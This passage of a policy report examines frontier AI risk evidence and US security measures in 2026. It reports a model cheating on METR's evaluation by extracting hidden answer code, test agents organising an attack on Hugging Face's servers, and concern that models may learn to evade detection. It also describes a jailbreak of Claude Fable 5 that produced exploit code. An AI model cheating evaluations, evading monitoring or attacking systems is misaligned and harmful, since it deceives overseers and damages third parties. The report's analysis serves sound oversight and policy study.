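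Forecasters erred in the opposite direction when they predicted what people can do with models rather than what models can do. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with the kind of laboratory work that worries biosecurity experts. The study randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone with harmless materials on tasks that together resembled the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

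Biology experts and superforecasters predicted that AI would more than double the success rate, with 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group completing the three core tasks. The actual rates were 5.2% and 6.6%, with no detectable difference between the groups.

So experts have tended to underestimate AI's test scores and, in this trial, to overestimate its effect in the physical world. A government that treats a surprising benchmark result as a forecast of harm could easily overreact, at least in biology. Long-term trends are steadier than single abilities. When METR couldn't get a reliable measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol, it relied partly on the long-term trend and judged that the model was probably not far beyond its rivals.

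The behaviour of AI systems is also easier to predict in general than in detail. Researchers have known for at least a decade that these systems find unintended ways to earn a reward. In its own account, OpenAI recalls a program that was supposed to finish a boat race but instead circled to collect the same targets. Researchers could have predicted that agents under test would cheat, but it would have been much harder to predict that hundreds of them would organise a joint attack on another company's servers.

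### What researchers can't yet measure

The wet-lab trial is weaker evidence of safety than its headline result suggests. Only nine people completed the core tasks, five in the internet group and four in the AI group, a far lower success rate than Hong and colleagues had planned for. They later calculated that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A statistical model combining the results from all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62 (a considerable help). The AI group also got further through most of the intermediate steps. For example, 69% of them managed to grow cells, compared with 55% of the internet group, though that difference narrowly missed the usual standard of significance.

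The trial left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, which would make a real attempt harder. It also used models from mid-2025 and participants with only four hours of training in using them, so better models or more skilled users might get better results. Most participants were students, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, so part of the difficulty seems to be hand skills that are hard to learn from text. However, Scale Labs, working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and university researchers, found that novices with AI did better than trained experts on several computer-based biosecurity benchmarks. Nobody has established how much of that advantage carries over to laboratory work with current models.

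For loss of control, the difficulty starts with the measuring instrument. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, counted in the hours a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In some attempts, for example, Sol extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR treated these attempts:

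| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

The upper end of the second interval is about five and a half years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol couldn't fully automate AI research, but based this on other benchmarks that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend.

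METR also found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported Sol's misbehaviour, since worse tendencies would probably have come to light as well. It published this on 26 June, the day agents first gained administrator control of the internal software service, according to OpenAI's timeline. The monitoring METR had praised covered models in use inside the company, but not the tests that went wrong. METR did warn that a later model might appear to misbehave less only because it had learned to avoid detection, and that testers can't tell whether this has happened without deep access to a developer's internal systems. It also disclosed that OpenAI had the right to approve its text, and told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

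*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) suggests that these gaps aren't isolated. It reviews the literature on each stage of ordinary risk management, from planning to reducing risks, and finds that most AI standards assume a system with a single defined purpose, whereas a general-purpose model's uses depend on how people prompt it and which tools they connect to it. Methods for anticipating misuse are immature, and most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

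Ziosi and colleagues distinguish problems on which scientists disagree, problems where AI practice conflicts with established risk management, and problems where everyone agrees on what to do but organisations don't do it. More research would help mainly with the first kind. OpenAI's failure to run its monitoring software on the July tests is an example of the third kind, because the software existed and OpenAI already used it elsewhere. The review doesn't measure how much is unknown. Ziosi and colleagues point out that a topic may have few listed problems because researchers don't yet understand it well enough to say what is missing.

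### What a poll of experts can establish

When governments lack measurements, they often ask experts. In late 2025, Saeri and colleagues asked 272 specialists to judge 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds of a Delphi study. The panel estimated that, if governments and companies carried on as they were, 18 of the 24 risks each had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe (such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses) by late 2030. It put dangerous capabilities in AI systems at 21.5% and reckless competition between developers at 16.6%. Assuming practical safeguards, it still put five risks above 10% and all 24 above 5%.

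Saeri and colleagues describe the percentages as summaries of what experts believe, and say they have not been calibrated against how often such events happen, which would be impossible for most of these risks. The 10% line is only a reference point, and small changes in the definition of a catastrophe could move a risk across it. An average can also hide disagreement among experts. If nine experts say 2% and a tenth says 90%, the average is 10.8%.

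The figures are also hard to combine. If the 24 risks were independent, with 18 at 10% and six at 5%, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be nearly 90%. If they overlapped completely, so that one disaster counted under every heading, the chance would be that of the most likely single risk, which is at least 21.5%. The risks plainly overlap, since the same cyberattack could come under several headings, but the study can't show by how much, so its answers are a poor guide to the overall danger.

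The panel's estimates are more useful for comparisons. The rounds of feedback remove some disagreements caused only by misunderstood definitions, and the same people judged every risk on the same scale. The panel also expected practical safeguards to reduce the harm, which is useful for a government to know even if every percentage is too high. Small differences in rank mean little, however. The confidence interval for dangerous capabilities runs from 16.9% to 26.4%, and for competition from 12.0% to 21.6%, so the panel's ordering of those two could easily be chance. These intervals describe the uncertainty in the panel's average, and they would be just as narrow if the whole panel were wrong.

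Experts have a poor record of predicting benchmark results and the outcome of the wet-lab trial, so their risk estimates could be too high or too low. That doesn't justify assuming the risk is zero. A minister who ignores the poll still has to rely on some other judgement about the same unknown quantities, usually an unwritten one.

### Is AI a normal technology?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject much of this alarm. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed societies greatly, but over decades. They distinguish between inventing methods, building useful products and getting people and organisations to adopt them. They argue that adoption is the slow step, especially where mistakes are dangerous, because firms have to retrain staff, change procedures and satisfy regulators, and that this gives society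 time to adapt.

They apply the same reasoning to specific dangers. Companies and regulators already know a good deal about accidents. Against misuse, the best defences often lie outside the model. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the sender is a salesman or a fraudster, so the email filter is a better place to stop the fraud. They expect an AI system that pursues the wrong goals to fail in minor roles before anyone gives it an important one. They consider a catastrophic loss of control speculative, and would rather make society resilient than restrict who can have powerful models.

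Some of the 2026 evidence supports them. In the wet-lab trial, high test scores led to little practical help, which fits their distinction between capability and use. Much of what went wrong at OpenAI was also familiar from ordinary computer security: shared credentials, an alert that staff underrated, and existing protections that weren't running. The damage was limited as well. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data, and Hugging Face's known losses fall far short of any threshold for a catastrophe.

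Their argument is weaker on timing. Slow adoption can't protect anyone from a system that causes harm before anybody adopts it, and the main model in the July incident was a prototype that OpenAI didn't intend to sell. Hugging Face was harmed as a bystander, and its own choices about when and how to use AI agents did not affect whether another company's agents would attack it. The expectation that a system will fail in minor roles first is partly right, since the agents misbehaved in May and June. But early failures protect people only if somebody recognises them and acts, and the staff let the test go on.

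Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to such tests, which is how engineers normally learn from accidents. This is fair if the next failure is also small enough to learn from, but we can't tell from this incident whether it will be.

### Which features hold for which risks

The evidence for complexity is strongest for loss of control. In the July incident, training, test design, shared software and missing supervision combined in a way that OpenAI hadn't anticipated, and investigators had trouble reconstructing what happened even with the records. The incident also provides evidence about failures spread across many systems, which had been scarce. Hundreds of agents built on two models influenced one another, and most made the same bad choice. But they were all in one company's test, which gives only a hint of how agents at dozens of separate banks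 might behave. Biological misuse still looks less complex, as Chin implies by describing it as linear.

There is good evidence that the abilities of new models are hard to predict, whatever the type of risk. The general kinds of misbehaviour have been easier to predict, and researchers had often described them in advance. The record of actual harm is too short to conclude much, and the largest controlled laboratory trial found a smaller effect than forecasters had expected.

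Knowledge is scarce for every group of risks, but the gaps differ in kind. A larger trial with current models and more experienced participants could answer much of what Hong and colleagues left open about biological misuse, at a known cost and probably within a year. For loss of control, a larger trial may not help, because a model that cheats makes the results unreliable, and if it hides its cheating, no one would notice. Cyberattacks fall in between. The July agents left little doubt that current models can find and exploit new weaknesses in real systems, but how often people will use this ability against others, and how well defenders will keep up, remains unknown.

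## What does it mean to treat frontier AI as a security threat?

Governments decide who is in charge of AI despite gaps in knowledge about it. On 4 October 2026 President Trump made Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, his chief adviser on AI and the head of a new body called the Super Intelligence Force. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) notes that Clayton, who oversees America's spy agencies, will now also lead broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy. Political scientists have a theory of how security officials come to take charge of a subject, which they have also applied to migration and climate change.

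### How a subject becomes a security matter

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. They belonged to the Copenhagen School. According to Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), its members worried that security language could lead to excessive responses outside the limits of law and ordinary politics.

In their account, securitization starts when an actor, usually a political leader, claims that a danger threatens the survival of something valuable, called the "referent object". This is traditionally the state, but it can be anything from an individual to humanity as a whole. The actor says the matter is urgent and asks for measures that the usual rules would forbid. An audience then has to accept the claim. If it refuses, the securitization has failed, and the actor has made only a "securitizing move",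 as E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* explains.

Suppose a defence minister tells parliament that a foreign laboratory is months away from a model that could shut down the country's power grid, and asks for the right to seize private data centres without going to court. The minister is the actor, the country is the referent object and parliament is the audience. If parliament agrees, the matter has left ordinary politics, where the owners could have sued and the opposition could have demanded evidence. If parliament refuses, the minister has to go through the courts.

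Scholars who use the theory study whether such a claim persuades people, and leave open whether it is true. Wæver called being a security matter "a quality, not of threats but of their handling" (quoted in E-International Relations' *Conceptualizing Security*). So officials who have securitized AI may still be right that the foreign laboratory is months away.

Stritzel (2007) complained that the founders of securitization theory had not yet developed their new idea into a comprehensive account of security. The theory also has trouble with secret decisions, because the audience may consist of a few officials and company executives. Clayton's appointment is hard to classify because it gives security officials the lead but no emergency powers. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* reports that the task force has 120 days to assess risks and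 opportunities, and that it will recommend ways to respond better under powers the government already has. Its other leaders include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers. The appointment alone isn't securitization by the 1998 definition. The process is further along by Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells' wider definition, under which officials can securitize a subject simply by handling it as a threat.

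### Threats, risks and ordinary politics

Officials often discuss security without naming an enemy or asking for emergency powers. Later scholars therefore distinguished threat-based from risk-based securitization, and both from ordinary politics. The last row of the table applies these categories to a model that can provide detailed information about dangerous viruses.

| | Threat-based | Risk-based | Ordinary politics |
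|---|---|---|---|
| What officials describe | A direct danger to survival, often from a named enemy | Conditions that could lead to harm | A problem that government can manage |
| What they want to do | Defend against the enemy | Improve governance and resilience | Find the best trade-off with other goals |
| What this justifies | Secrecy and exceptional powers | Precautions and safety margins | Compromise |
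| Example | Make the test results secret and bar foreigners from the model | Require tests, and block answers well before they become dangerous | Weigh the danger against the model's value for medicine |

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells see drawbacks in both kinds of securitization. Talk of threats keeps a country in a constant state of crisis and draws money and attention away from other needs. Talk of risks can make insecurity seem permanent and encourage people to police themselves.

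They looked for these patterns in 25 American texts by government bodies, scientific and technical organisations, and two news outlets (CNN and *The New York Times*). Using text-analysis software, they tagged passages with 30 codes, such as "risk", "adversary" and "regulation". They took the first codes from the theory and added others after an initial reading. Then they counted how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together.

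"Security" was the most frequent code, with 1,367 passages, followed by "risk" with 1,135. "Threat" had 383 and "adversary" 255. In these texts, at least, people who wrote about threats or adversaries rarely wrote about regulation. "Risk" appeared with "regulation" 66 times, but "threat" did so only seven times. "Adversary" appeared with "militarization" 18 times and with "regulation" once.

Language also differed by institution. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, "regulation" made up 20.3% of codings and "militarization" 1.6%. In the 2019 interim report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president, "regulation" made up 3.3% and "militarization" 10.7%. The commission mentioned China 696 times. A 2024 State Department statement contained neither threat nor risk language. Most of the scientific groups described a danger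 to humanity as a whole.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells suggest that each body uses the language of its own mission. They also consider whether the president's politics matter, since most of the threat-based documents come from Trump's first term and most of the risk-based ones from Biden's. They call the evidence inconclusive, partly because a 2020 Trump order reads more like risk management.

A sample of 25 texts can't separate these explanations. The commission's report and Biden's order come from different institutions, years and presidencies, and any of these differences could account for the contrast. The government documents were selected because they dealt with national security, technological risks or emerging threats, so the counts can't show how much of all official talk about AI concerns security. Long documents can also dominate the totals. "Militarization" made up 43.7% of the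 codings in a Congressional Research Service report, but the service writes background briefings, and one on AI and national security will contain many military terms whether or not its writer wants emergency powers. Above all, the theory requires an audience that accepts the claim, and counting a speaker's words can't show whether anyone accepted it.

The two researchers conclude that managing risks is a better long-term approach than identifying enemies, because it is easier to sustain and to coordinate with other countries. They would like governments eventually to bring AI back into ordinary politics. This advice rests more on earlier scholarship about securitization than on their counts. They also argue that developers can report their training and test results, as Biden's order required, without any security framing, since drug makers and aircraft manufacturers already do something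 similar. They think a security framing would probably be needed for a system in which the government registers, monitors and controls every AI model above some level of ability.

### The tools and how they work

Officials who treat frontier AI as a security threat can draw on tools that governments developed for weapons and espionage. *After Mythos*, a 2026 memo by Rosen and Covino for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, explains how the United States could adapt several of them. They wrote it after Anthropic judged its Mythos Preview model too capable at cyberattacks to release to the public.

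Under a classification system, officials grade information by the damage its disclosure would do. They share it only with people who need it for their work and hold a clearance, which requires a background investigation. American clearances normally go only to citizens, which is a serious constraint in AI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that 47% of top AI researchers in 2022 had studied in China as undergraduates. Clearances also take time, so Rosen and Covino propose a reserve corps of experts whom the government would vet in advance and call up in a crisis.

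Intelligence agencies could watch foreign AI programmes as they watch foreign missile programmes. Rosen and Covino estimate that Chinese developers are seven to eight months behind the American frontier. They propose that agencies track this gap by monitoring rivals' computing centres, models, military doctrine and movements of skilled staff. They also want officials to decide in advance which signs should trigger a response, such as tighter export controls.

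American export controls already cover advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Under the "deemed export" rule, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. In June 2026, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two of Anthropic's models, three days after one of them launched, and the controls covered the company's own foreign employees, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, Louise Marie Hurel's commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI. Controls are easier to enforce on chips, which have to cross a border physically, but engineers can still adapt. According to Abiri, the Chinese company DeepSeek used chips that export rules had made less powerful to train a model comparable to one of OpenAI's best for about 6 million dollars (although the full cost of development was probably much higher).

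A model's weights are the numbers set during its training, and anyone who copies them has the model. A thief could run it without the developer's safeguards, and nobody could recall it. Rosen and Covino want technical standards for high-security data centres, including tamper-resistant hardware and "confidential computing", which keeps data encrypted even while a chip is processing it. They suggest starting with a small pilot to find out what this costs. Protecting the weights can't stop a rival from building an equivalent model independently or training one on the original model's answers.

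Some tests of AI models have to be secret because the answers are secret. Testing whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon requires an examiner who knows how to design one, and most Americans with that knowledge work in government weapons laboratories. Rosen and Covino add that the government's testing agreements seem to cover only models that companies intend to release, so they could miss more capable models that companies keep for internal use. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July ran on such a model.

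A government can also take control of AI development. In the mildest form, the American president can use the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to make companies prioritise government orders. Biden used it to require reports on powerful models. In the strongest form, the state would run development itself. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, to reach artificial general intelligence as fast as possible. This means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. A state project could impose strict physical security and stop a training run by order. However, the state would also be competing to develop the technology first, which would give the officials running the project reasons not to stop it.

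Deterrence means convincing a rival that an action would do it more harm than good. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a version for AI, in which any state that bid for dominance would expect its rivals to sabotage its project, first by cyberattack and in the extreme by bombing data centres. Nuclear deterrence works partly because satellites can count missile silos, but a data centre training a dangerous model looks much like one answering customers' questions. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells mention a pre-emptive strike on data centres as an extreme result of national rivalry. Critical Legal Thinking describes the more general problem, the security dilemma. When one state arms for its own protection, its neighbours can't tell whether it plans to attack, so they arm too, and everyone ends up less safe.

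### Pursuing security through ordinary regulation

Protecting an AI laboratory against spies doesn't require putting an intelligence agency in charge of it. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) examined seven American systems that make companies follow security rules, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and interviewed experts from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity.

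They identified four elements that such a system needs. Someone must have the authority, money and expertise to run it. Security requirements must specify what companies have to protect and how well. Inspectors or auditors must verify compliance. And there must be penalties, or benefits that the authority can withdraw. A weakness in any of these made a system less effective at getting companies to comply. For example, a developer could meet detailed standards on paper and still leave its weights exposed if nobody checked.

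Mitch and colleagues then sketched four models for AI developers and rated each one.

| Model | Who runs it | How it gets companies to comply | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | A new institute in the Commerce Department, under an act of Congress | Inspections, government break-in tests, rising penalties, suspension | High | High | High |
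| Authorisation for federal use | The agency that manages federal purchasing | Loss of government customers | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | A consortium of companies | Loss of the certificate, with public disclosure | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Each company | Market pressure | Low | Low | Low |

The ratings are informed judgements, since none of the four models exists yet for frontier AI. Mitch and colleagues don't recommend any one model. They think strict government standards may be justified if leaders believe frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, and lighter models if leaders take a more measured view.

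The model that scores highest on security is a regulator. It has a statute, published duties and penalties, and it belongs to the Commerce Department rather than an intelligence agency. Its standards would still include protection against foreign states, so it would need advice from people who know what those states can do. But Mitch and colleagues concentrate on theft, misuse and sabotage, and an inspector looking for ways into a laboratory might overlook ways out, which was the problem in July.

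### The case for a security lead

Security agencies have long experience with opponents who hide and adapt. According to Anthropic, whose account Hurel cites in the RUSI commentary, a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercially available model in late 2025 to automate most of an operation against about 30 targets. An annual audit of the developer would do little against such a group, and publishing the signs that reveal its activity would help it avoid detection.

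Some of the most useful information is secret. A developer can see what a customer types into its model, but not what else the customer buys or who they call. An intelligence agency may know about the purchases and calls but not what the customer asked the model. Rosen and Covino therefore want the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to combine classified intelligence with what the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal testing body, learns from companies. The office would pass warnings to the agencies that defend power stations and government networks.

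Kevin Frazier argues in The Regulatory Review that AI changes who can do harm. Only advanced state programmes could once develop biological weapons, he writes, and while it is feasible to monitor a state's access to certain chemicals, nobody can monitor everyone. This argument supports a role for security agencies less than it first appears to. If there are too many possible attackers to watch, the best place for controls may be the few companies that build the models, and regulators also know how to deal with companies. Given the results of the wet-lab trial, the evidence that AI changes who can do harm is weaker for biology than for cyberattacks.

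Frazier has a better argument about scope. He would limit security controls to AI abilities that create new kinds of threat, and leave school tutoring software and scheduling systems to the laws that already cover them. He also expects both American parties to support this, as they agree on national security more readily than on regulating content.

Security bodies also have existing powers and far more money. The Commerce Department needed no new law for its June order, whereas a new regulator has to wait for a statute and then hire staff. The United States set aside more than 100 billion dollars for intelligence in the 2024 fiscal year. Rosen and Covino are asking Congress to give CAISI at least 84 million dollars a year, less than a thousandth as much.

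### The case against, and the best replies

Secrecy prevents outsiders from checking whether officials are right. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order under which developers can voluntarily give the government early access to certain models. Hurel points out in the RUSI commentary that outsiders can't see which models qualify, because the threshold is classified. She contrasts this with the European Union's AI Office, which can demand information and evaluate models under powers set out in a published law. The wet-lab trial shows why outside checks matter. Experts' forecasts for it proved far too high, and if those forecasts had been classified and nobody had run a public trial, officials might still be relying on them.

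Defenders of the security framework can reply that independent reviewers can check secret work. In the United States, congressional committees, inspectors general and a special court examine classified programmes, and agencies can clear outside scientists to repeat a test. A government can also publish its criteria while keeping the dangerous details secret, which is close to what Hurel recommends. These measures would answer much of the objection, but the reviewers would still depend on the agency for access, and few people would be able to spot a mistake.

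A second worry is the concentration of power. Wæver warned that states may use securitization to expand their own power without good reason. Hurel adds that companies which negotiate with the government one at a time are easy to pressure. A firm that wants defence contracts, or fears a blacklist, will find it hard to refuse a "voluntary" request. One reply is that a few companies already hold most of the power over frontier AI, and voters can't remove a company's board. This is a good reason to have some public authority, though not necessarily a secret one. That authority works best when a legislature sets its limits, including an end date, and courts can enforce them. An executive order that the president can rewrite at any time offers much less protection.

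Accidents fit the security framework badly because they have no enemy behind them. When the agents attacked Hugging Face in July, no foreign state had told them to. Clearances and export controls would not have helped, and the main human failure was that nobody who understood the warning stopped the test. An official trained to ask who is responsible for an attack could lose time looking for a culprit.

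Security institutions do, however, have experience with accidents involving dangerous technology, because armed forces have had to keep nuclear weapons safe from their own crews and equipment. Cyber defenders can also contain an intruder before they know who or what it is. Rosen and Covino want CAISI to test for loss of control, and propose a council of experts that would meet as soon as an AI incident passed a set severity. All this fits risk-based securitization fairly well. But military secrecy can keep outside engineers from learning from accidents for decades. In 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A government engineer concluded in 1969 that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe, but his memo became public only in 2013.

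The last objection is that rivalry between states becomes a reason to drop safeguards. Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country should win the AI race first and deal with safety afterwards. He finds this belief in both the United States and China, though in a narrower form in China, which in 2023 dropped a plan to license all generative AI services but kept its security assessments and content rules. If every government reasons this way, each one's effort to win leaves all of them more exposed, a result he calls "mutually assured deregulation".

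According to Abiri, the belief depends on three assumptions. The first is that a lead lasts. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, although the United States had about ten times as much computing power for AI. User votes are a rough measure of the abilities that matter for security, and scores on older tests tend to converge as good models approach the maximum. But even Rosen and Covino, who want to protect the American lead, measure it in months.

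The second assumption is that safety rules slow companies down enough to matter. Abiri replies that good rules can speed things up. The median review of a new drug in the United States fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress introduced company fees and other reforms. This shows that a well-funded regulator with deadlines is faster than one without them, but review still takes time. Abiri also reports that the Chinese company Baidu waited about six months for a mandatory security assessment of its chatbot. That is a large delay when the lead is only seven or eight months. He concedes that badly designed rules do harm, and cites the American banking reforms that followed the financial crisis, which raised banks' costs by more than 50 billion dollars a year.

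The third assumption is that arriving first makes a country safer even without safeguards. Abiri thinks the reverse, because deregulation removes protections the country needs against its enemies, such as screening synthetic DNA orders and testing models for dangerous abilities. If a rival obtains the same abilities a few months later, the country has given up its defences for a brief advantage.

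Officials who favour a security approach can accept all of this, because treating AI as a security matter doesn't require deregulation. Abiri himself accepts that AI raises real national security problems, and wants stronger regulation for that reason. The military has also set some of the strictest safety standards. In announcing its report *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, the AI Now Institute complains that developers and technologists are using talk of an arms race to bring AI into military systems under weaker standards than officials set for nuclear systems during the Cold War.

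Clayton gives a different answer, that the lead itself offers protection. "Being first will better enable us to address those risks", he told the *Wall Street Journal*, according to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026). This could be true if the leading country uses some of its seven or eight months to test its models and strengthen its defences before rivals catch up. But a government that believes any delay helps China will find it hard to use even one month that way, and Trump has argued that strict oversight would weaken the United States against China.

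## What happened when the United States used security powers on AI models in 2026?

The Trump administration came into 2026 promising to keep regulators away from AI companies. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that in May, Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, said the White House was studying a security review of new models before their release and compared it to drug approval. By mid-June, Trump had ordered a voluntary review in which an intelligence agency would judge the models, and the Commerce Department had used export law in a way that led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide.

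### The executive order of 2 June

Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but rejected the draft a few hours beforehand. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR Group, links the rejection to objections that his former AI adviser David Sacks had reportedly raised. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) mentions concerns that the draft could make American AI less competitive. Trump signed a revised version on 2 June. BGR Group calls it scaled back, but Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) describes the two versions as nearly identical, so it's hard to tell how much the objections changed the order.

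The official text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Trump credits America's lead in AI partly to the fact that "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", and adds that advanced AI also raises new national security questions. He gave his officials 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a review that works as follows:

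1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cyber defence agency, CISA, design a classified test of models' abilities in cyberattack and defence.
2. The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether a model it is working on qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
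4. The government and the developer choose those partners together, so that organisations such as power companies can strengthen their defences early.

The text counts the 30 days from the model's release to trusted partners, which may come well before its public release. Several summaries instead describe the 30 days as a period before the model's release or deployment. The text sets no minimum, so a developer could offer a single day and still take part.

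The review covers only cyber abilities, so a model that could guide a novice through growing a virus would not qualify if it were mediocre at hacking. Trump also ruled out using this part of the order to create any compulsory licence or approval for new models, and the order gives nobody a right to enforce it in court. Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, notes that developers will learn the results only "as appropriate", that officials have no deadline for replying to developers, and that a company has little chance of challenging a classified decision about its model.

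The order also determined which part of the government would judge new models. The Commerce Department had more experience testing commercial models, since its testing body, CAISI, had carried out more than 40 evaluations. But Trump gave Commerce only a consulting role in designing the review and did not name it among the bodies the NSA's director should consult about the threshold. Ten days later, Commerce acted on its own under a different law.

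### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable, the public version, had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block requests for help with hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

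Amazon researchers then found a way of prompting Fable that got past some of its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Fable identified several software vulnerabilities and produced code showing how to exploit one of them. Rasser, of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, writes that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly passed the findings to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. He calls Amazon a competitor, though it also sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service.

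The administration's account of the next few hours comes mostly from unnamed officials. According to The Executive Brief's *In 24 hours, White House exports controls hit Anthropic's Fable 5*, a summary of press reports, the White House had the NSA look at Amazon's findings, and officials felt they had "proof". They urged Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for more time and information and made no commitment. A senior official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem.

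At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. He ordered the company not to give either model to any foreign national anywhere without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's report in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Because Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, it suspended both models for everyone. The programmer Simon Willison, whose script queried Fable about once a minute, recorded that the model stopped working at 9:59 p.m. (Willison, 2026).

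Lutnick wrote that officials saw a risk of military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern obtaining the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He gave a legal ground for the ban but not the evidence behind it. Anthropic complained the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that it had received only verbal evidence.

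On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick, in the letter allowing this, reserved the right to change the list of approved users "at any time". He withdrew all the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned to the public on 1 July. Accounts that put the shutdown at 18 days count only to 30 June, so customers waited slightly longer.

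In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic promised designated officials earlier access to some future models, along with staff and computing power for testing.

### Did the evidence justify the order?

Anthropic maintains that the technique did not unlock the abilities that make Mythos dangerous. It tested other models and found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including some much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration code. If this is right, the order kept almost no capability from foreign military intelligence agencies, which could have used Kimi instead.

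Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts backed it in an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions, although it is unclear from the Reuters report how many had seen Amazon's findings. There is less public evidence for the government's position because officials never published the analysis they said they had.

Officials still had some reason to worry about more than the first few vulnerabilities. Only Fable's safeguards separated the public from a model that Anthropic itself describes as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. If a simple prompt could get past one safeguard within three days of release, another might get past the rest. Anthropic distinguishes minor jailbreaks (ways of bypassing a model's safeguards) from "universal" ones that unlock a wide range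 of dangerous help, and nobody had found a universal one for Fable. But the company admits that governments have no agreed standard for deciding when a jailbreak is serious enough to act on. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, by the export lawyer Dilyn Loveless (2026), gives the government's best argument, which is that officials can stop the export first and judge the technical merits later.

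That argument is good for the first few days but weakens after that. Testing whether older public models could do the same things should take only days, and Anthropic published a first claim about this on the evening of the order, but the controls on Fable lasted until the end of the month. Anthropic also says that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's own testers had a high opinion of the safeguards whose weakness had led to the order, though it isn't clear when they reached that view.

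### Was it legal?

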